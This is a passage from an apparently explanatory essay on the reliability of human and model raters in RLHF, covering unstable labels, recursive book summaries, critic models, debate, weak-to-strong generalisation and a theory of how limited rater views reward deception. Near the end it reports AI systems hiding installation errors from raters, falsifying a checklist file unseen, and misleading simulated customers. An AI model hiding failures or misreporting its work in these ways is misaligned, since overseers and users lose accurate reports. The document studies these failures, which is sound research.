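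Failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary. Someone can have a good reason for preferring one of two unfamiliar texts and then forget which one they chose, especially if both answer the same question and only one is still visible. In ordinary labelling, the software stores the choice when the rater clicks, before any swap could happen. Wu didn't ask people to choose again and lists test–retest checks as future work.

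The experiment casts more doubt on raters' explanations. The reasons raters gave for swapped choices were about as long as their other reasons and took about as much time, so a developer who asks for written reasons to check that raters have thought about their choices would have accepted most of them. There is also some evidence that swaps can change what people want. Wu cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues in which swapped choices of faces carried over into later choices, which should not have happened if people's preferences were firm.

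Participants in Wu's study agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu connects this with unstable labels. But the participants could disagree with the original crowdworkers even if everyone's preferences were stable, because the crowdworkers had judged their own conversations and the participants were judging other people's.

Using language models as raters has its own problems. Wu calmly but falsely told fifteen models that they had preferred the other response. Nine of them almost always objected, but they could reread the reasons they had given. When the models had given a choice without reasons, one of them, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5% with reasons. When Wu instead told the models that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

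### Reversing the labels by degrees

Wu tested how much unreliable labels matter by training reward models on the same dataset with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random. For a model with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on untouched test labels by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, so a developer who watched only accuracy would hardly notice the effect. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, or about 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters.

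Random reversals shrink the gaps but don't change the order, as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed. The coin-tossing raters of the beach post have the same effect. This limits the harm, because picking the best of several answers uses only the order, and in reinforcement learning a lower $\beta$ can partly make up for smaller gaps.

Real training falls short of this ideal. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its pick on about 20% of the test pairs. The correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29, so it was relying more on a superficial feature. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses, and scored the choices with the uncorrupted model. At 50% corruption the choices were no better than random, as expected, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. Yet the corrupted model's own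 scores kept rising as the number of responses grew.

When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the model changed its pick on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the labels with the largest gaps. Wu concludes that instability is most harmful on close pairs, where people are also least sure. But a rater with no preference would choose at random, which would reverse only about half of the close labels. If two answers are equally good, random labels give an average gap of zero, which is correct. Such labels waste money without skewing the model, unless something such as position or length influences the rater's choice.

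### No preference, or one made up on the spot

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things that a label can record. A rater may have no attitude and answer only because the task demands it. Philip Converse (1964) found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. A rater may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Such a preference can depend on the form of the question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that ratings and rankings of the same outputs imply significantly different preferences. A preference that a rater really holds should be stable over time and across wordings, fit her related views and predict what she does.

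Whether an inconsistent rater has a weak preference or none affects what a developer should do with her answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But if she has no attitude, repeated answers can't reveal one.

For evidence they turned to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' replies in conversation. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them:

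| What the scores seem to reflect | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

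We can't infer from these counts how common each kind is, because the team selected cases in which the scores had changed. The team also assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were labelled "no attitude". To estimate how common inconsistency is, they count 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs of near-identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 involved the same reply, and people can reasonably give different replies different scores.

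Inconsistent scores for greetings probably do little harm. A rater whose score for "Hi there!" varies widely may still reliably prefer it to an insult, and a developer gains little from ranking two polite greetings.

Wording can shift average scores as well as individual ones. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. Two requests about finding weaknesses in an app asked for much the same thing, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a similar share of raters (24%) gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the wording caused this 15-point gap, adding raters would not remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the reactor requests equivalent, though a rater could argue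 that the one that mentions "ignoring alarms" is worse.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent raters pull verdicts in one direction. Nobody in PluriHarms had scored the same request twice, so the team measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme such as privacy or self-harm:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of her scores of the same size}}$$

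The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. The team then drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each request was harmful. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

The paper's headline claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The two counts add up to 28, which is close to 18.6% of 150, so the headline figure may combine both. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone changed the verdict for about 11% of requests. The abstract also states that filtering moves average scores by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

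A more basic objection is that the measure compares a rater's scores for different requests on the same theme, instead of retesting her on the same requests. A theme contains mild and severe requests, which a careful rater should score differently. A strict rater who puts everything about self-harm near 100 will look consistent because she is strict, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Most raters' scores did vary less within themes than in random groupings, so they weren't answering at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

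### Raters under strain

A rater's preferences might also change as she works. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to distressing material makes raters favour replies that comfort the user immediately and delay advice. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no findings about raters. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. Much less is publicly known about the people who rank chatbot replies.

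Testing the hypothesis directly requires each rater's choices in order, with times and topics, and companies rarely release this data. If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for unconditional comfort should grow with exposure. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable once researchers had controlled for changes in topic, model and instructions, or if individual raters' choices didn't drift within a session.

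Outsiders can audit only the finished models. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five replies to each. It measures, for example, how early a reply offers comfort and how much comfort it gives relative to advice. Extra comfort only on the distressing prompts would fit the hypothesis, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that deliberate training for warmth might produce the same pattern. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about tired human raters.

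A more informative experiment would randomly assign some raters to see distressing material and repeat the same comparisons early and late in the session. It would need ethical review because it could harm them.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

Asking a rater the same question again is the only usual remedy that directly tests whether her preference is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to flag only extreme cases. About one in twenty raters who would agree with themselves 70% of the time in the long run would do so on half or fewer of 20 repeats, and would therefore appear to be choosing at random.

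Asking several people the same question shows which pairs they disagree on. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and were unanimous on 57.8%. Their answers can't show whether any of them would make the same choice again. A developer who wants one model for everyone may not need to know, because unrelated changes of mind average out over many labels. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, random halves of the labels gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. Stable averages like these don't help a developer build a reward model for one person.

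A "no preference" option lets raters avoid recording a preference they don't have. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged 209 pairs of responses and could call the two equally good. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%, so in most disagreements one group saw a difference and the other didn't. A forced choice would have recorded those ties as preferences. However, a hurried rater may call two responses equal because she missed the difference. Christiano and colleagues gave their raters separate "tie" and "can't tell" buttons, which at least let an honest rater show whether she judged the responses equal or couldn't decide.

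People don't notice that an option's position affects their choice. Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings took the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason. Randomising the order of answers gives each one the favoured position equally often, but it doesn't correct for the effects of length or tone, which stay with an answer wherever it appears.

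Dropping items makes sense for greetings and other content that nobody has reason to rank, but it is riskier for close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs with a "much better" verdict, because weaker preferences were less stable. In the studies of Reddit summaries, however, leaving out uncertain or disputed pairs tended to make reward models worse, even though each of those labels is unreliable.

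None of these remedies detects a rater who is consistently wrong. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass a retest, and someone who misses the same false claim in a summary both times may pass too.

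## Summaries of whole books, and help for raters who cannot check the output

A rater who knows what makes a good summary may still be unable to judge one because she hasn't read the original. A Reddit post takes a minute or two to read, but OpenAI's raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a book. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly fiction and averaging more than 100,000 words, using feedback from raters who hadn't read them.

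### Summarising the summaries

The team divided the task into steps that a person can check:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of around 600 tokens, about 200 for a typical book.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, so that it can follow the story.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
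4. The model keeps summarising its own summaries until only one is left, usually after two more rounds.

Every step is a summarisation task, so one model can do them all. The team trained it on demonstrations and comparisons, much as in the work on Reddit posts. To counter the preference for longer summaries, they told raters to pick the summary that made better use of its length. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

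A rater judged each summary only against the text that the model had just summarised. In the first round, that was a page or two of the book. In later rounds, it was a set of the model's own summaries, which the rater had to take as correct. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these steps. Wu and colleagues estimated that, in the time it took to collect 100,000 labels, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

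The short steps also made it practical to test fairly whether demonstrations or comparisons help more, which the study of Reddit summaries had not done. The same trained raters supplied both, for a model with 6 billion parameters that summarised passages from the start of each book. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. But 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations, and raters made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote demonstrations. On short passages, at least, once the model has learned the basics, a skilled writer improves it more per hour by making comparisons than by writing demonstrations.

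### What readers of the whole book found

To test the finished summaries, the team needed people who had read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. The books had to be new because the model also used what it had learned in training. When the team gave it a Harry Potter book with the characters renamed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort.

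Two raters read each of the 40 books. Each wrote a summary and scored the other rater's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were much better on average.

Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulate. If each step keeps an important fact 90% of the time, the fact survives four steps only about 66% of the time, although each rater saw a step that usually went well.

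Raters can't detect some errors at the step where they occur. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, but the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A rater who saw only the passage couldn't have caught the error. In the next round, the false proposal is part of the text that raters treat as correct, so they would have to mark down a summary that mentioned a dance.

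The summaries also lose details whose importance becomes clear only later, such as a clue in a mystery. The team trained each step on its own score and passed no reward between steps, so the model received no penalty for leaving the clue out of a passage summary, even if the final summary then couldn't explain the ending. A slow build-up of love or resentment gets lost in the same way, because each sign is too small to include in a chapter summary.

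Readers complained that the model confused characters, listed events without connecting them and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. All six nonfiction books ranked in the top 11 of the 40 by average summary rating, which fits the idea that dividing the task hurts most when a passage's meaning depends on the rest of the story.

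Wu and colleagues wanted raters to use the lower-level summaries as an aid and consult the original text when something looked wrong. They decided against it because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and because it would have made the raters' task harder. Readers can still trace a claim in the final summary back through each round of summarizing to the passage it came from. This helps more with false statements than with omissions, because if the summary leaves out a presidency, for example, there is no sentence to trace.

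To rate one step, a rater needs to know what a good summary is and read a few pages. The developers need to know that the task can be divided without losing what matters, and Wu and colleagues do not establish which tasks can be divided this way.

### Critiques written by a model

Developers can also help the rater find flaws in an output without splitting it up. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques of answers, assuming that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. In an example from their data, an answer says that a story is set in a medieval kingdom. The critique says that the setting is a video game, and anyone can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

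Raters read answers to questions about a passage and listed every flaw they could find. Some also saw up to eight critiques written by the model, and those raters reported about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Raters found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's own answers without the critiques, and in 78% with them.

Raters might report more flaws only because they accept bad advice. To test this, the team had people write answers and hide a flaw in each. These writers then checked whether raters had found the flaw and whether the raters' other criticisms were valid.

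| Answers with a planted flaw | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| False flaws reported per answer (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With help, raters reported about two additional valid flaws for each additional false one, but they still missed the planted flaw more than half the time. Most of the extra flaws they found across the experiment were minor, though they also found more serious ones.

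RLHF uses comparisons, though, rather than lists of flaws. Saunders and colleagues had first tried helping raters with comparisons, measuring accuracy against the judgement of five unassisted raters. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate, but the gains from the model's critiques were small enough to be noise. This standard may have hidden some of the benefit, because a rater who used a critique to spot something the other five had missed would have been counted as wrong.

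The model also couldn't put everything it had learned about flaws into words. The team sampled two answers and chose between them either by the model's own estimate of whether each had a flaw or by how serious a person judged the model's critique of each to be. Choosing by the model's estimate gave better summaries, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A rater who relies on critiques will miss any flaw that the model can detect but can't explain.

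### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to Python code written by ChatGPT. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF, so raters had to decide which of several critiques was best. That isn't obviously easier than judging the code. In the 2022 study, raters agreed about 75% of the time on both critiques and answers.

To address this, the team had contractors insert a subtle bug into working answers and describe it, then rank critiques of the altered code. A contractor who has planted a bug knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

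In one example, a function should open files only inside the folder "/safedir", so the code checks that the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that this is insecure, partly because another folder could have a similar name. For example, the path "/safedir2/notes" would pass the check. A programmer who might never have thought of this can confirm it in seconds, but someone who can't read code has to trust the critique.

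CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. But CriticGPT also reported many more trivial or imaginary bugs than people did. Contractors who started from its critique were more thorough than those working alone. They reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT alone, but still more than unassisted contractors. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so their job changed partly from searching for bugs to filtering a list.

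CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it flagged a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down "flawless" answers that severely only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some critiques may also have swayed the second rater toward a harsher rating.

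McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted labels because doing so was too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better models, but acknowledge that critics could introduce new, consistent biases. If every rater uses the same critic, they can all miss a flaw that it always overlooks.

### Hearing both sides

Critics mostly argue against an answer, but a persuasive model could also defend a bad one. Researchers therefore compare two forms of help: debate, in which models argue for opposing conclusions and a judge decides between them, and consultancy, in which the judge hears a model argue for only one conclusion.

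*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made human judges significantly more accurate and corrected far more of their beliefs than it reversed. Consultancy, in which judges hear one-sided advice, made them more confident but no more accurate. Rating schemes that use confidence to decide which labels to trust can therefore go wrong, because a rater persuaded by such advice can be as confident as one who knows the answer.

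When weaker AI models acted as judges, the effects of debate ranged from significant improvement to decline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which also used models as judges, found that debate succeeded in its experiments only if the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. On programming-contest problems, debate made no significant difference for either of two pairs of models. One-sided explanations helped judges recognise correct solutions but also made them endorse more wrong ones.

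Human raters probably also have to check the criticism themselves. A critic can save a rater the search for a flaw, but the rater must be able to confirm that the flaw is real. She must also know what was wanted to judge whether a real flaw matters more than the other answer's faults.

### Trusting the model to generalise

Raters could instead label only the outputs they can judge, in the hope that the model applies what it learns to the rest. This sometimes works. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and about code, though its raters had hardly covered either. The book summariser did as well when raters labelled steps from only the opening part of each book as when they labelled steps from the whole book. In both cases, though, some people could check the results.

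For outputs that nobody can check, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed an analogy. A small model plays the human rater and a large one plays the system that is too advanced for humans to judge:

1. Train the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model, the student, on those labels.
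3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student with 75% accuracy has recovered half the gap, and one with 63% has recovered a tenth. This test differs from one where only easy cases are labelled, because the supervisor labels every case and gets some wrong.

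The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of it and almost never more than 20%.

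A student can surpass its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task from pretraining, so the labels only have to show which task is wanted. The supervisor's mistakes also seem to be hard for the student to copy, and larger students copied fewer of them. But the loss still rewards copying, and with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would repeat every mistake and do no better than its supervisor. When the gap between the models was large, reward-model students often improved and then got worse within the first pass through the data. Choosing the best moment to stop requires correct labels, which developers wouldn't have.

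Burns and colleagues tried to discourage copying by adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its predictions, even where they contradict the label. On language tasks with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works if the student is mostly right when it confidently disagrees with the label, but a supervisor who can't judge the hard cases can't check this directly.

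For reward models, first training the student on the text of the conversations and answers, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. The result remained far from the ceiling, and Burns and colleagues list the contrast with the language tasks as an open question. One possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model what a positive review looks like but not how a particular company wants its assistant to weigh accuracy against tone, so the student would have to learn this from the labels. The team measured only the reward models' accuracy and trained no policy against them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would withstand optimisation.

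The analogy is probably too optimistic, as the team acknowledges, for two reasons. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a future model may imitate human mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4's training text also probably included people doing tasks much like these, but nobody will have written examples of work beyond human ability.

Later theoretical work also finds that the supervisor limits what the student can learn. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's classification errors. According to these bounds, the supervisor must generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the student must not train on its labels for too long. For regression, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms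 its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Without those assumptions, disagreement could just as well mean that the student has learned something else. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) returns to reward models, in a setting where preferences shift between training and testing, and its title suggests that gains measured on familiar data may not be reliable.

A rater who labels only the cases she can judge still has to know what was wanted and which cases she can't judge. Even if her labels on the easy cases are perfect, the model may learn to write summaries that are faithful, or ones that merely look faithful to someone who has read only the passage being summarized. On most passages of a novel these are the same, so the labels reward both equally. They differ only in cases like the request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice*. To find out which the model has learned,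 somebody has to judge a sample of the hard cases properly. For the book summaries, that took two readers for each of 40 books, or roughly a thousand hours of reading.

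## Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters of book summaries saw one step at a time and had to trust the rest. People who rate AI agents are often in the same position. An assistant may visit websites, run programs and edit files before it reports back, and the rater sees only the report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF rewards in such cases.

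### What training then maximises

The theory needs a few definitions:

- A *state* is the full situation at one moment, including whatever the rater can't see. A *history* $h$ is the sequence of states from start to finish. Its true return $G(h)$ is the total reward it earns by the rater's own values.
- The *observation* $O(h)$ is what the rater sees of the history, such as a log file. Different histories can produce the same log.
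- The *belief* $B(h' \mid o)$ is the probability that the rater gives to history $h'$ after seeing $o$.

Since the rater can't score the history itself, she scores her expectation of it:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B\big(h' \mid O(h)\big)\, G(h')$$

Lang and colleagues assume that she compares two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these believed returns as the scores. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, provided that the same history always produces the same observation. Training then maximises the second of these two averages, although the developer wanted the first:

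$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[G(h)\big], \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(h)\big]$$

The policy learns to maximise the return that the rater believes it achieved. If she knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about what it had probably done, her estimates would be right on average and this would do no harm. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. In their main model, the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can learn to exploit them.

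### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can think too well or too badly of a history. The overestimation error $E^+$ and the underestimation error $E^-$ measure by how much:

$$E^+(h) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(h) - G(h)\big), \qquad E^-(h) = \max\big(0,\; G(h) - G_{\text{obs}}(h)\big)$$

Write $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ for the averages over a policy's histories. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows

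- *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, so that it looks better while the rater overestimates it more;
- *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$, so that it corrects the rater's doubts at a real cost.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest for planning. If the student spent the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser would learn more about it, but they would have no time left to plan. "Deceptive" here covers any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it is intentional.

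The main theorem says that if the best policy under $J_{\text{obs}}$ is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not best under $J_{\text{obs}}$, then the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. By the definitions above,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the optimal policy but a lower $J$. Estimation errors account for the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$, so the selected policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal one. More overestimation with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower $J$ is overjustification. The result also applies to DPO.

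### A hidden failure

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has installed a driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install a toolkit that needs it. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can run the installation normally, so that a failure leaves an error in the log, or it can suppress error messages. The user considers a hidden failure 1 point worse than a visible one.

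The rater sees only the log. If it mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have failed and hidden the failure, for a return of −5. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, she estimates the return at −2. When the log shows a failure, she correctly estimates −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her estimate by 2 points, even though it lowers the actual return by 1.

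If the toolkit installs successfully half the time, the averages are:

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True return | Return the rater believes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the toolkit, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the toolkit, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. The policy fails in half of its runs, and the rater overestimates the return by 3 in each of those, so the average overestimation is 1.5.

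A more suspicious rater would prevent it. If $q$ is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees a silent log, and $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding one, then hiding pays whenever

$$q < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the assistant does better to show its errors only if she is more than 83% sure that silence means failure. This threshold falls as her dislike of hidden failures grows, and at $r = 5$ it is 50%.

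But suspicion can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that the toolkit installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver, and that the rater is 90% sure that silence hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but to the rater it looks like −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5 and looks that way to the rater too, which makes it the best-looking of the three options. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF select stopping, because a hidden attempt leaves either the same log as stopping or a visible success, and so on average looks better than stopping.

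Too much trust causes problems when the log omits successes instead. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant has installed a programming language and can add a library. A failed installation always logs an error, but a successful one leaves no trace unless the assistant turns on a long report that the user dislikes. If the rater assumes an empty log means success, the assistant skips the library and gets credit for installing it. If she assumes it means the assistant did nothing, the assistant produces the long report. Either way, it never learns to install the library without the report, as the user wants, because that attempt might log an error and doing nothing can't.

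Lang and colleagues trained small policies on the choices of a synthetic rater that follows their formula. In the toolkit example, the policies switched from one behaviour to another exactly where the mathematics predicted. The library example had four exceptions. These runs confirm the calculations, but no people took part, so they don't test whether human raters form beliefs this way.

### When developers can work backwards from the rater's choices

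Ordinary RLHF ignores the rater's limited view, which is part of the problem. A developer who knew what the rater saw and believed could try to correct for this. The developer can use the rater's comparisons to infer the return she believes each log has, up to a constant. That believed return is an average of the true returns of the histories that could have produced the log, weighted by how likely she thinks each history is. This gives the developer a set of linear equations, which may or may not determine the true returns.

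In the library example they do. Suppose that the language is worth 1, the library adds 5 and a failed attempt costs 1. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success gives the silent log a believed return of 5.5. From her choices between other logs, the developer can tell that a visible failure costs 1, and that installing the language and then visibly failing is worth 0. Installing the language and stopping must therefore be worth 1. That leaves one unknown, the value $x$ of a quiet success:

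$$5.5 = 0.9\,x + 0.1 \times 1$$

The solution is $x = 6$, which is correct, and a policy trained on it would install the library quietly.

In the toolkit example, the equations don't determine every value. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and the true value of both histories is 11. If the rater thinks them equally likely, we can infer from her choices only that their values average 11. She would make the same choices if success with errors shown were worth 1 and success with errors hidden were worth 21. More comparisons can't distinguish these possibilities, and an algorithm that chose the second pair would train the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for what the choices leave undetermined. They also construct a case in which some of the rewards that fit the rater's choices lead to worse behaviour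 than ignoring her limited view would.

They tried the correction in four toy settings where ordinary RLHF had missed the best policy. Given the rater's exact beliefs, the corrected method found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. The method failed in the fourth, the toolkit example with even odds, where the assistant kept hiding errors. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs leads to only a small error in the return.

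Even an approximate model of a rater's beliefs is hard to get, since nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped the ball. To calculate the return, one multiplies how strongly each feature is present by how much the rater values it, then adds the results. If a rater praises a robot hand that only appeared to hold the ball, a developer who knows what she believed can attribute her praise to grasping instead of to what the hand actually did.

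This determines the return if the rater's beliefs about the things she sees vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Developers don't have a list of her features either. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model can be enough if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and its features translate into hers by a linear map that fits her beliefs. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tried it.

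### From optimal policies to trained models

The theorem describes a policy that has fully optimised a score fitted to unlimited comparisons, which real training only approximates. Developers can learn from the theorem which way a rater's limited view pushes the policy, but they need experiments to measure how far a model moves in that direction.

Lang and Forré cite two experiments in which trained systems misbehaved in ways the overseer couldn't see. In both, the overseer was a program. In one, by Cloud and colleagues (2024), the overseer couldn't see whether the policy had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the policy learned to approach the ghost. In the other, by Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model altered a file without the overseer's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist looked complete.

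Lang and colleagues' theory applies less well to advice given to a customer, because it assumes that what the rater sees depends on what happened and not directly on what the system does. This leaves out systems that describe their own results, such as a shopping assistant whose answers are most of the customer's information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop to study this case. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, chooses among three products. The assistant has a table of each product's features, with some entries marked "not specified". The customer can't see the table and has to ask the assistant.

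The customer rates the assistant after the conversation but before finding out whether the product has the feature. Liang and colleagues measured the actual outcome as a utility, which was −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the customers and supplied the labels, so no human judgement went into the training. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice, which Liang and colleagues used to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. As the models trained on ratings given before the outcome, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose and their true utility fell. In the shop, the utility of Llama-2-7B's advice ended up below zero, so customers would have done better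 on average to buy nothing. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in similar simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

### What the assistant learned to say

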